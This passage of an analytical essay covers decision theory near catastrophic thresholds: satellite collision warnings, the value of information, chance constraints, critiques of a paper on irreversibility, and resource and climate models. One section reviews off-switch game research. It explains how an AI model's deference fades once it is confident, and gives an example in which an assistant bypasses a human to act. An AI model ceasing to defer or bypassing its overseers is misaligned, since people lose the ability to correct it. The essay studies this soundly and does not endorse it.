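|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on p | 100 m | 490,000 | 88 | 1 in 530 |
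| Threshold on p | 400 m | 0 | 1,000 | none |
| Within 3S | 100 m | 900,000 | 11 | 1 in 910 |
| Within 3S | 400 m | 14.4 million | 11 | 1 in 15,000 |

At S = 100 m, the threshold misses nearly 9% of collisions, yet an encounter without a warning has only about a 1 in 11 million chance of ending in a collision. Both figures are correct, but the critics average over the encounters that end in a collision, while the Bayesians average over the encounters that look alike to the operator.

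At S = 400 m, the threshold detects nothing, and the overlap rule keeps its detection rate by giving 16 times as many warnings as at 100 m. Which rule is better depends on the loss from a manoeuvre. Elkantassi and Davison derive the threshold from the losses. If a manoeuvre reliably prevents the collision, the operator should act when p exceeds the loss from the manoeuvre divided by the loss from a collision. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a collision loss 10,000 times the manoeuvre loss. Elkantassi and Davison prefer methods that need no prior, but say that a Bayesian approach would be right given reliable prior information for each encounter.

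### What operators do

NASA's conjunction analysts have kept the threshold on p. Hejduk and colleagues recommend treating a low value that comes from poor data like any other low value, although they agree that it is no assurance of safety. They compare low values from good and poor data to two cases of cars in a large parking lot. Two cars known to be at opposite ends are far apart. If all we know is that both cars are somewhere in the lot, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but better information might show that they are.

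Hejduk and colleagues argue against acting in the second case because satellites already face a large risk that nobody can reduce. They estimate that about 95% of the debris capable of ending a mission is too small to track. They see little sense in large manoeuvres to avoid poorly tracked objects while operators accept the risk from untracked ones. This is a good argument against putting unlimited effort into ambiguous warnings. But a particular ambiguous warning may still be worth acting on, depending on its own risk and the effort needed to reduce it.

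The number of extra manoeuvres is the more persuasive evidence. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) counted NASA's conjunction warnings from October 2018 to December 2023. The table gives the number per spacecraft per year, as of half a day before closest approach. An encounter is "critically diluted" if its p is below the threshold but would exceed it if S were smaller and the estimated miss distance stayed the same.

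| Altitude | p above 1 in 10,000 | Critically diluted | Overlap at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 0.95 | 1.13 | 75 |
| 350–500 km | 8.06 | 3.88 | 248 |

An overlap rule would require a manoeuvre about every five days in the higher band and five times a week in the lower one, which Hejduk and Snow consider more than operators would accept. Responding to critically diluted encounters as well as to the usual warnings would be a much smaller burden. It would roughly double the number of serious events in the higher band and increase it by about half in the lower one, which they think operators could manage. Some services already use a worst-case value when they lack the data for an ordinary one. The tracking service Satcat, according to its documentation, *Risk metrics*, computes a maximum probability if the uncertainty of one object's position is missing.

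Hejduk is also a co-author of the 2025 paper by Carpenter and colleagues, which is more favourable to the alternatives. It compares p with a measure of how compatible the data are with a collision, using 19,317 real encounters that the researchers altered to create equal numbers of collisions and misses. Both measures did well when the misses were wide, but when the misses were narrow, the compatibility measure detected more collisions for the same rate of false alarms. However, almost no real encounters are collisions. Carpenter and colleagues call for a trial on a large set of historical data before operators switch, because controlling false alarms is often the greater concern.

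### One encounter and many

An operator's collision probabilities are calibrated if they match how often collisions happen, so that 0.5% of the encounters given a probability of 0.5% end in a collision. A calibrated operator may still be unable to tell dangerous encounters from harmless ones. An operator with no tracking data who gives every encounter a probability of 1 in a million is calibrated if that is the true collision rate, but never issues a useful warning. An operator with perfect data gives every encounter a probability of 0% or 100% and is also calibrated. For the same two satellites on a collision course, one calibrated operator can therefore report 1 in a million and another 100%.

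A low p is evidence of safety only to the extent that the data have lowered it from the prior chance. Suppose again that the prior chance of a collision is 1 in a million, R is 10 m and the estimated miss distance is 100 m. With S = 15 m, p is 3 in 10 billion, so the data have lowered the chance of a collision by a factor of more than 3,000. With S = 1,000 m, p is 1 in 20,000. This is below NASA's threshold but 50 times the prior chance, so the data are evidence of danger. Leaving the satellite where it is can still be the right decision, if the loss from a manoeuvre is more than 1/20,000 of the loss from a collision. The low p justifies that decision on average over many such encounters. An operator judged only on p could lower it by tracking less.

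Operators can hardly check directly whether such small probabilities are well calibrated. Carpenter and colleagues count only one missed detection, the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The calculation therefore relies on the prior and on the stated size of the errors.

Hejduk and Snow recommend judging a warning rule over a satellite's whole life by multiplying the chance that the satellite would be hit if it never manoeuvred by the share of collisions that the rule fails to detect. If the lifetime chance is 4 in 10,000 and the rule detects 90% of collisions, the remaining risk is 4 in 100,000. But if S is more than 71 times R whenever the operator has to decide, no encounter can reach a p of 1 in 10,000. The rule then detects no collisions, and the lifetime risk stays at 4 in 10,000, even if every probability the operator computed was calibrated.

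## When more information helps and when it harms

A satellite operator can bring a computed collision probability below the threshold for action by collecting less tracking data, but few people would call that an improvement. A theorem of decision theory supports their view by showing that free information never lowers expected utility for a single agent that maximizes it. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will survive more often, and its conclusion may not hold for agents that obey a risk limit or for groups of agents that react to one another.

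### One agent and free evidence

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. On the theory Ayer was criticizing, each number is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered ten years later with a proof in a three-page note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reviews Good's proof and its forerunners, which include an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by Leonard Savage.

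Let u(s, a) be the utility of action a in state s. With belief b, the most that the agent can expect is

V(b) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(s, a).

The expected utility of a fixed action is linear in the belief, just as the belief risk of a fixed walk is. V follows whichever of these straight lines is highest, so it is convex: its value at an average of several beliefs is never above the average of its values at those beliefs. An observation o turns b into bₒ, and the possible new beliefs average out to b. Therefore

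Σₒ P(o) V(bₒ) ≥ V(b).

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing, and the right side is that of choosing at once. An agent that looks first can still do whatever it would have done without looking. It gains nothing only if one action is best after every possible observation. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) shows that the gain is at most a constant times the expected distance between the new belief and the old one, so evidence that hardly moves the belief can't be worth much.

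Information source B is a garbling of source A if somebody could produce B's signals by adding noise to A's signals, without looking at the state. David Blackwell's 1953 theorem, as Sulganik and Zilcha (1996) state it in *The Value of Information*, is that every expected-utility maximizer likes A at least as much as B, whatever its prior and utilities, exactly when B is a garbling of A.

Both results assume that observing does not itself lower utility or change the state, and that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. They concern the agent's own expectation, so a particular observation can still mislead it. Neither result requires mistakes to be reversible, because the utility function may attach any finite loss to a catastrophe, and a multi-step plan that specifies what to do after each possible observation counts as one action. For an agent that cares only about survival, with utility 1 if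 it survives and 0 if not, V is the highest probability of survival that any plan can achieve, and observing under these assumptions cannot lower it.

### A warning signal that raises the risk

Most agents want something besides survival, and they may use information to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose an agent can stay put, which is safe and earns nothing, or go ahead, which earns 1 point if it is safe and loses 99 if it is fatal. If p is the probability that going ahead is fatal, its expected value is 1 − 100p, so the agent goes ahead when p is below 1%. An agent that prefers to go ahead but has a risk limit of 1% would make the same choices.

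A signal now warns the agent with probability 0.6 if going ahead is fatal and 0.05 if it is not. At a prior risk of 2%, the agent stays put without the signal. A warning raises the risk to 20%, so the agent still stays put. If there is no warning, the risk falls to 0.85% and the agent goes ahead. The probability that going ahead is fatal and the signal fails to warn is 0.4 × 2%, so the signal raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 0.8%, whereas perfect information would keep it at zero.

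If the prior risk is 0.8%, the agent goes ahead without the signal. A warning raises the agent's estimate of the risk to 8.8%, so the agent stops. The signal lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.8% to 0.32%.

| Prior risk | Information | Goes ahead | Chance of catastrophe | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | Never | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | Signal | 93.9% | 0.8% | 0.14 |
| 2% | Perfect | 98% | 0 | 0.98 |
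| 0.8% | None | Always | 0.8% | 0.20 |
| 0.8% | Signal | 94.6% | 0.32% | 0.63 |
| 0.8% | Perfect | 99.2% | 0 | 0.99 |

Expected points rise with better information at both priors, as Good's theorem implies. At a prior of 2%, the chance of catastrophe rises and then falls as the information improves, because an imperfect signal can lead the agent to take the risk without being accurate enough to protect it. The risk is worth taking by the agent's own valuation. Somebody who cares only about the agent's survival, and who can't change its rule, would do better to hide this signal from it at a prior of 2% and show it at 0.8%.

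The damage has a ceiling. An agent that never goes ahead at a risk above 1% can't face a total risk above 1% from one decision, whatever signal it receives. The worst signal for a prior of 2% would leave the risk at exactly the limit whenever the agent goes ahead, and identify the remaining fatal cases with certainty. It would create a 0.99% chance of catastrophe. (Repeated decisions would add to this as any constant risk does.)

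### Paying not to know

Now suppose the agent earns its point simply for going ahead, and only the risk limit holds it back. At a prior risk of 0.8%, it always goes ahead without the signal, but the signal stops it 5.4% of the time. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.054 points to avoid seeing the signal. Perfect information also lowers its expected score, but by less, because it stops the agent only in the 0.8% of cases where going ahead is fatal.

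Operations researchers have argued about this effect since the 1970s. Chance-constrained programming selects the best plan among those that satisfy a chance constraint. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which a planner using this method assigns a negative value to information from a sample and an even lower value to perfect information. The lower value is as odd as the negative one, since perfect information should be worth at least as much as a sample.

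The agent with the risk limit reproduces both parts if the signal gives no false alarms. Suppose such a signal warns with probability 0.6 when going ahead is fatal. At a prior of 0.8%, it stops the agent 0.48% of the time, while perfect information stops the agent 0.8% of the time. The agent would give up 0.0048 points to avoid the signal and 0.008 points to avoid perfect information.

Good's theorem doesn't apply here because the agent can no longer ignore what it sees. Once a warning has raised the belief risk to 8.8%, the limit forbids an action that it permitted before. Sulganik and Zilcha study this situation in general. In one of their examples, a manager who receives a signal about the firm's prospects may no longer trade its shares, because the law prohibits insider trading.

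Better information provably still helps everyone if every action permitted after a vaguer signal is also permitted after any more precise signal that could have turned into it with added noise. At a prior of 2%, an agent without the signal may only stay put. It may also stay put after any signal, so the condition holds and the signal can't reduce its reward. At a prior of 0.8%, the agent may go ahead without the signal but not after a warning, so the condition fails.

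Adding more options after each signal is not enough to fix this. Sulganik and Zilcha give an example with two equally likely states and four actions. With full information, the agent can choose action 1 or 2 in the first state and action 3 or 4 in the second. With no information, the agent sees a signal unrelated to the state, and can take only action 2 half the time and only action 4 the other half. Suppose that action 2 scores 1 point in the second state, action 4 scores 1 point in the first, and nothing else scores. The fully informed agent has more options after each signal, but none of them scores in the current state, so it gets zero. The uninformed agent's only available action scores half the time, so it averages half a point.

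### Is the paradox in the constraint or in the valuation?

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming in the 1950s, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They separated the two parts of the dilemma and complained that Blau had only sketched his wider objections about the contrast between Bayesian decision theory and classical statistics. Others saw the difficulties as a reason to abandon the method. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) compares it with an approach that assigns a penalty to corrective action after things go wrong, and calls chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

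The dispute revived when Jagannathan, in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), derived values for sample information by a Bayesian method. Irving LaValle had already compared the best achievable results under different information structures in *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986). In his *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987), he objected that Jagannathan had changed the problem, because adding a utility function produces an ordinary utility-maximization problem that is not equivalent to the constrained one. Information never has negative value in the new problem, but this does not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan replied in *Response* (1987) with a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*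 (1987), then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

The go-or-stay example illustrates LaValle's point. The agent that loses 99 points in a catastrophe and the agent that only obeys a 1% limit make identical choices. At a prior of 0.8%, the first values the signal at +0.43 points and the second at −0.054, because the second agent's reward leaves out the catastrophes that the signal prevents. If the limit stands in for a real loss, whoever sets the limit should value information by that loss, and the negative value disappears. This doesn't change the incentives of an agent that really is rewarded only for going ahead, so that agent still has a reason to leave its warning device switched off.

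A designer could remove that reason by applying the limit in advance to the average risk of the whole plan. Ignoring the signal is then always permissible, so free information can't have a negative value. But if the prior probability that going ahead causes catastrophe is 0.8%, a plan to go ahead no matter what stays within a 1% limit, even if the agent will have perfect information. An agent rewarded for going ahead would follow this plan even after learning that catastrophe was certain.

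The freedom to ignore evidence matters just as much for an agent that considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected value. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can't hurt such an agent if the agent can choose a policy of ignoring the signal, but can hurt it if it has to act on the signal.

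Climate policy has the same problem on a larger scale. Economists often look for the cheapest way to keep warming below a target with a stated probability. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, note that this method can give future climate information a negative expected value. It can also leave no permissible policy if scientists learn that the climate is too sensitive for any policy to meet the target. To avoid both problems, they apply cost-risk analysis, an existing method that weighs the risk of overshooting the target against the cost of reducing emissions. According to the University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026), Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz have since modified cost-risk analysis so that damages economists can quantify and dangers covered by a precautionary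 target enter the decision separately.

### Does irreversibility reverse the value of information?

*Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, January 2026) makes a much stronger claim about games in which the players share a belief about a hidden state and failure is permanent, as in bankruptcy, sovereign default or revolt. When the players' confidence falls below a threshold, they switch to actions that can cause the failure, such as withdrawing their money. Kirk concludes that more precise information makes collapse more likely over every finite period, and that sensible players will therefore choose to know less.

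The argument starts from the fact that more informative signals spread the players' possible beliefs more widely around the same average, which is also the fact behind Good's theorem. The second step, which Kirk calls Lemma 1, is that the probability of survival is a concave function of the belief near the threshold. If so, Jensen's inequality implies that the wider spread of beliefs lowers the average probability of survival. The conclusion that information lowers survival therefore depends on Lemma 1.

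Kirk's definition of the threshold makes the lemma false. Below the threshold the chance of failure in the next step is at least some positive number, and above it the chance is zero, so the chance of survival jumps at the threshold. A function that is concave on an interval can't have a jump inside it. For example, suppose a bank's depositors all withdraw if they think it less than 80% likely to be sound, and that a run always destroys the bank and nothing else does. The chance of survival is then 0% when their confidence is below 80% and 100% when it is above. If their confidence is 81% and a small piece of news moves it to 79% or 83% with equal probability, the chance of survival falls from 100% to 50%. If it starts at 79% and the news moves it to 77% or 81%, the chance of survival rises from 0% to 50%.

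Larger pieces of news have the same effect. Suppose an audit passes 95% of sound banks and 40% of unsound ones. If depositors think a bank is 90% likely to be sound, the audit lowers its chance of survival from 100% to 89.5%. If they think it is 70% likely to be sound, a run is certain without an audit, and the audit raises its chance of survival from 0 to 78.5%. Kirk's intuitive explanation is that news can push beliefs into the failure region but can't raise the chance of survival above 100%. That explains only the first case.

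In a longer proof in the appendix, Kirk replaces the jump with a kink. This contradicts the definition, because the chance of failure is now the same just below and just above the threshold, and only its slope changes. With the inequality as Kirk writes it, the slope of the survival curve increases at the threshold. That makes the curve convex there, like the letter V, not concave as Kirk concludes, so information helps around the kink.

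Kirk's verbal description fits the opposite inequality. If the risk of failure falls steeply as confidence approaches the threshold and barely changes after that, survival rises steeply and then levels off, which makes a concave kink. But correcting the sign would not prove the lemma as stated, because the proof doesn't restrict how the curve bends on either side of the kink, and a concave kink at one point doesn't make a whole neighbourhood concave. The correction would also remove the sudden switch that was supposed to produce the result.

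Kirk also analyzes a benchmark game in which two players repeatedly choose to continue or withdraw, and a single withdrawal causes permanent failure. The hidden state θ is 0 or 1, and each player sees θ plus normally distributed noise. In Kirk's analysis, a player withdraws after a signal below some threshold, and this threshold tends to a value below 1 as the noise vanishes. Equation 7 then gives a limiting failure probability of 1 when θ = 1.

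With the stated threshold, the chance that at least one player withdraws when θ = 1 tends to 0 as the noise shrinks. The signals cluster more tightly around 1, so fewer fall below a threshold that doesn't approach 1. If the threshold is 0.5, this chance is 29% when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 4.5% at 0.25 and about 6 in 10 million at 0.1. Kirk uses the limit of the normal distribution function at plus infinity, but the function's argument goes to minus infinity. Players with such a threshold would still withdraw when θ = 0, which equation 7 doesn't cover.

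The payoffs don't support a threshold of this kind. At the threshold, a player must be indifferent between withdrawing, which has a payoff of zero, and continuing. Kirk's condition for indifference sets the product of three factors equal to zero: the discounted reward, the probability that θ = 1, and the probability that the other player continues. All three are positive after any finite signal, so the condition has no solution.

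The appendix offers a similar game as proof that transparency can destroy every viable equilibrium, but one survives. Continuing together yields a positive reward if θ = 1 and nothing if θ = 0, and failure yields nothing from then on. If one player always continues, the other can't gain by withdrawing, whatever the signals are. "Both always continue" is therefore an equilibrium with either precise or vague signals, and nobody ever fails in it. Kirk uses this same equilibrium to show that opacity saves the players, but overlooks that it also exists when signals are precise.

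In the paper's last example, a single decision maker, a colonial power, chooses how heavily to tax a colony and how precise its own reports on unrest will be. A revolt would permanently end its rule. By Good's theorem, better reports can't lower the colonial power's expected revenue if they are free and it can adjust taxes in response. Better reports could encourage heavier taxes and so make revolt more likely, just as the warning signal encouraged the agent to take more risk at a prior of 2%. But the colonial power would then judge the extra revenue to be worth the extra risk.

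### Where information does cost lives

Parts of Kirk's conclusion still hold in narrower settings. If a policy is fixed and the belief is on the safe side of its threshold, new information can only do harm, as with the bank at 90%. The agent with the 1% limit was in the same position at a prior of 2%, where it stayed put unless a signal led it to move.

More generally, information is harmful when an opponent has it. Suppose a garrison can guard only one of two gates, and an attacker who picks the other gate destroys the fort. An attacker with no information picks the guarded gate half the time, so the garrison has a 50% chance of survival. If the attacker has a scout who is right 85% of the time, that chance falls to 15%. Survival here is concave in the attacker's belief because the attacker picks the gate with the lower survival probability, and each gate's probability is linear in that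 belief. This is Good's theorem applied to the attacker, since the garrison loses whatever the attacker gains.

Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can even harm everyone at once by making insurance impossible, a result that Sulganik and Zilcha connect to their own. For example, suppose drought will destroy the harvest of one of two villages, each equally likely to be hit, and the other will have enough food for both. If neither knows which will be hit, both gain by agreeing to share, and both survive. If a forecast reveals which village will be hit before they have signed the agreement, the lucky one has no selfish reason to sign. Before the forecast arrives, each village therefore faces a 50% chance of starving because of it.

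Neither village can avoid the harm by ignoring the forecast, because the other will act on it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) treats such harm as common enough that the more useful question about a given game is what share of the possible changes in information would reduce a player's expected utility. Limits on which changes are possible also matter because they may rule out all the harmful ones.

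In all these examples, somebody's reaction to the news is fixed or serves other interests. Irreversibility makes the losses more serious, but it isn't what makes the information harmful. If the villages stood to lose money instead of lives, the forecast would still prevent them from insuring each other.

### Deference that rests on uncertainty

AI researchers have used Good's reasoning to argue that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In the original game, an AI assistant can take an action, switch itself off or wait for a human's decision. The human knows whether the action is good and permits it only if it is. Both receive the same payoff, which is zero if the assistant is off.

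Suppose the action is worth 10 points if the human wants it and −10 if not, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the human wants it. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Waiting loses no points itself and reveals what the human wants, so the assistant never does worse by waiting.

The incentive to wait shrinks as the assistant becomes surer that the human wants the action. If q is the probability that the human doesn't want it, waiting beats acting by 10q points, which is 4 points at q = 40%, 0.1 at 1%, and nothing at 0%. If asking takes 0.2 points' worth of the human's time, the assistant stops asking once q falls below 2%. Garber and colleagues mention earlier work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the main results of the original game require human feedback to be free.

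This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty about what people want gives the assistant a reason to accept correction, but only until it has learned all it can. If its model is right, little is lost at that point, since it will do what the human would have chosen. An assistant whose model leaves out the human's real preferences is dangerous because it may become certain that the action is worth 10 points when it is really worth −10. Waiting would still save the human 10 points, but the assistant computes the benefit as zero. The walker whose rangefinder had an unmodelled offset similarly grew more confident while moving closer to the edge.

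Garber and colleagues drop a different assumption, that the human knows everything the assistant knows, and let each of them see only part of the state. They prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait. They also prove that if the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, some optimal pair has the assistant never wait.

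When each knows something that the other doesn't, the assistant may have to bypass a perfectly rational human to get the best result. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant obtains deletion code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code pays zero, and running it pays as follows:

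| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human must decide from the version alone. Running unknown code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the human forbids it on the first and allows it on the second, for an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, while the human answers as before. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. The only change is that legacy code also runs on version 1.0, where it works. Nobody is worse off in any of the four cases, and the computer never crashes.

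If either the human or the assistant could tell the other everything they had seen, the code would run only where it works and the payoff would rise to 2. More information or communication never lowers the best expected payoff in these games. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or giving the assistant less information, can make the assistant defer less.

Suppose that in the file-deletion game the human doesn't know the version either. The best achievable payoff is then 1/2, which they can get if the assistant always waits and the human always says yes. If the human learns the version, the best payoff rises to 7/4, but to get it the assistant has to bypass the human for legacy code, so it waits half as often. The human had no real influence when the assistant always waited, because the answer was always yes. The informed human is asked less often but stops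 the code that would crash the computer.

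## When the only evidence is not having fallen

Some thresholds give no sign of where they are until someone crosses them, so the only evidence beforehand is that every step so far has been safe. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, compares this to blowing up a balloon. Most people know roughly how large balloons get before they burst, but not when a particular one will.

### What survival does to a belief

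Suppose the walker has gone as far as x and returned. Bayes' rule removes every cliff position below x and divides the probability of all the others by 1 − F(x), so that they again add up to 1. The risk of going d units further is then

[F(x + d) − F(x)] / [1 − F(x)].

For a small advance d, the risk of falling is about d times the hazard rate, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where f is the density of the walker's original belief. The risk curve is now zero up to x, where it starts rising with a slope equal to the hazard rate. Surviving to x does not change the relative odds of any two boundary positions beyond x.

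Whether the next step is riskier than the last depends on the shape of the belief about where the cliff is. The table gives the risk of moving one more unit under three beliefs, and in each case the risk starts at about 1%. The first belief is uniform between 0 and 100, and the second is exponential with a mean of 100. The third is Pareto, with probability 100/(100 + x) that the cliff lies beyond x.

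| Distance survived | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 2% | 1% | 0.66% |
| 90 | 10% | 1% | 0.52% |
| 99 | 100% | 1% | 0.50% |

Under the uniform belief, the cliff must be somewhere in the remaining ground, which shrinks with every advance. The exponential belief is memoryless, so the risk ahead always looks the same as it did at the start. The Pareto belief gives so much probability to very distant cliffs that a long safe walk mostly suggests the cliff is far away.

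Under the uniform belief, surviving still lowers the risk of walking to a given point. A walk to 60 has a risk of 60% at the start and 20% once the walker has survived to 50.

Survival is poor evidence about which of the three beliefs is right. The walker's chance of reaching 50 safely is 50%, 61% or 67%, depending on the belief, so a walker who began with equal confidence in all three would still give the uniform one 28% afterwards. But the risk of the next unit differs by a factor of three between the uniform and Pareto beliefs. That risk therefore depends largely on what the walker assumed before setting out, whereas good measurements would eventually outweigh the initial belief.

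### A cake of unknown size

In 1976 the economist Murray Kemp asked how fast to eat a cake of unknown size. Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, restates the problem in terms of the hazard rate. The owner of a resource such as an oil deposit consumes it at rate q, gets utility u(q), discounts the future at rate ρ, and gets nothing once the resource runs out. If Q is the amount consumed so far, the owner maximizes

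∫ e^(−ρt) u(q) [1 − F(Q)] dt.

The factor in square brackets is the probability that some of the resource is left. An owner who stops eating gets nothing, so stopping for good is never optimal while there may be more, and the hazard rate affects only how fast to eat. If the hazard rate rises without limit as the amount eaten approaches a known maximum size, the owner should eat ever more slowly. If the hazard rate is constant, the best rate of eating is constant too. If it falls, the best rate of eating eventually rises.

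With u(q) = √q, a discount rate of 5% a year and an exponential belief about the cake's size with a mean of 100 units, the best rate of consumption is 5 units a year, and the cake lasts 20 years on average. If the mean were 200 units, the owner would eat 10 a year, and the cake would again last 20 years on average. An owner who knew there were exactly 100 units would start at 10 a year and reduce the rate by 10% a year.

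Loury was one of the economists who found the constant rate for exponential beliefs. In *The Optimal Exploitation of an Unknown Reserve* (1978), the reserve's owner learns only from how much they have already consumed. Loury called the omission of exploration regrettable, since a real owner could drill test wells.

### When standing still pays

Stopping becomes attractive when the resource renews itself. *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) studies an aquifer that rain refills. If the water falls below some unknown level, salt water may intrude and ruin the aquifer permanently. A manager who pumps only as much as the rain replaces has a lasting income and no risk, because the present level has already proved safe.

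Lowering the water further brings a gain but puts this permanent income at risk. The manager should stop when the hazard rate times the lost income exceeds the gain. A manager who knows the threshold approaches a single best level from any starting point, but one who doesn't know it should stay put anywhere within an interval of levels. In that interval, lowering the water further is too dangerous, and letting it rise sacrifices income without making the aquifer any safer.

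Tsur and Zemel work through a case with a constant hazard rate. With their numbers, a manager with a full aquifer would lower it by 1 unit if there were no danger, but by only 0.59 units under the threat of salt water. If the water is already 0.8 units down when the manager takes over, it should stay there. Two otherwise identical aquifers can therefore remain at different levels forever if earlier managers lowered one further than the other without letting in salt water.

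Diekert asks how quickly to reach the stopping point. In his model, an owner consumes some of a renewable resource each period, and consuming more than an unknown threshold destroys it. The owner should raise consumption either once, at the start, or never. The total risk of going from the present safe level to the final one is the same in one step as in ten, so a limit on each step does not cap the total. The owner learns nothing from surviving the early steps that would change the plan, and going slowly only postpones the benefit.

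For example, suppose utility equals consumption, the owner values each period at 95% of the one before, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. By Diekert's formula, an owner who has consumed nothing should go to 52.6 units per period, at a 53% risk of losing everything. One who has safely consumed 40 has more to lose and should take a smaller step, to 51.6, at a 19% risk. One who has safely consumed more than 51.3 should not increase consumption.

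Climate models tend to produce a more gradual advance. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) simulate a policymaker who learns about a climate tipping point by observing each period whether the system has shifted. They treat the possible threshold temperatures as equally likely, so each further tenth of a degree is riskier than the one before. Warming should stop where the benefit of further emissions no longer justifies the damage and the risk of tipping. The best carbon tax rises more strongly over time than in a model without tipping points, and peak warming is up to 0.5°C lower. In an earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), they found that tipping points raise the best near-term tax by up to 45%.

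Diekert identifies two features of the climate model that can make several steps better than one. A larger overshoot of the threshold does more damage, which favours caution on each step, and the economy can build up capital only gradually.

### Catastrophes that arrive late

The rule that ground is safe if someone has stood on it without falling needs two assumptions. The first is that the cliff edge doesn't move, since erosion can undermine a path that held yesterday. The second is that anyone who crosses the edge falls immediately, because if the fall is delayed, someone who is still standing may already have gone too far.

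In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) compare the second problem to skating on thin ice. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, but the ice may hold for a while, and a skater who turns back will be closer to shore when it breaks. In their model, the planner can't see the crack. They suggest that the Greenland ice sheet may have begun melting this way without anyone knowing.

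They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet occurred. Suppose the cliff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the walker goes straight to 50 and stays there, and the delay is exponential with a mean of ten years. The probability of still being unharmed after t years is

0.5 + 0.5 e^(−t/10),

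where the second term is the probability that the catastrophe is under way but has not arrived. The legacy is the second term divided by the whole sum.

| Years at 50 | Legacy | Risk that one more unit triggers a new catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 2.0% |

On arrival, the walker has learned nothing, so the legacy is the original probability of a cliff before 50. The walker has to stand still for decades to conclude that the ground so far is safe, whereas if falls were immediate, not having fallen would show this at once. As the walker becomes surer of this, the estimated risk of the next unit doubles.

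Tsur and Zemel's model in effect sets the legacy to zero. Many other economists give the catastrophe a probability per year that depends only on the present state. It then happens sooner or later even if the planner stops advancing, which Liski and Salanié interpret as a legacy of one. Their own rule covers everything in between. Let G(Q) be the gain from a slight advance at level Q if there were no catastrophe, D(Q) the damage from a catastrophe, h(Q) the hazard rate, π the legacy and 1/α the mean delay. A planner who has been advancing steadily should stop when

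G(Q) = α/(α + ρ) · [(1 − π) h(Q) D(Q) + π D′(Q)].

The first term in the brackets is the expected damage from triggering a new catastrophe. The second is how much a further advance would worsen one already on its way. The fraction in front discounts both for the delay; with a mean delay of ten years and a discount rate of 5%, it is two thirds.

If the damage hardly depends on how far the planner has gone, the second term is small, and a high legacy is a reason to go further. Liski and Salanié illustrate this with a pandemic in which too many infections may break the health system. A planner who puts production ahead of preventing deaths stops at an infection level of 50 when the legacy is zero, but at 110 when it is one. They call this fatalism, since the planner enjoys the benefits while they last. In a version of Kemp's problem with delay, where the cake is a safe carbon budget of unknown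 size, a high enough legacy can make it optimal to emit without limit, which triggers the catastrophe for certain.

A planner who puts more weight on preventing deaths does the opposite in response to the same evidence that something may already have gone wrong. This planner imposes a complete lockdown when starting from an infection level of 230, and the lockdown lasts longer when the legacy is higher. If the health system holds, the planner gradually relaxes the lockdown and lets infections return to 230, but not beyond.

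How quickly survival reassures the planner depends on the assumed delay. Liski and Salanié choose an exponential delay because it makes the problem tractable. If the mean delay in the example were 50 years instead of ten, the legacy after ten years at 50 would still be 45%. Someone who doesn't know the typical delay can't tell how much a decade without a catastrophe should reassure them. In their model, once the planner has triggered a catastrophe, retreating can reduce the damage but can't stop or postpone the event. The model therefore leaves out a strong reason to retreat where early action could still reverse the process.

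### Whether a known edge deters a group

When several people share a resource, each keeps the gain from their own advance while all bear the risk. Diekert finds that they can still agree to advance once and then stay put, but they usually go further than a single owner would. The table extends the earlier example to ten users.

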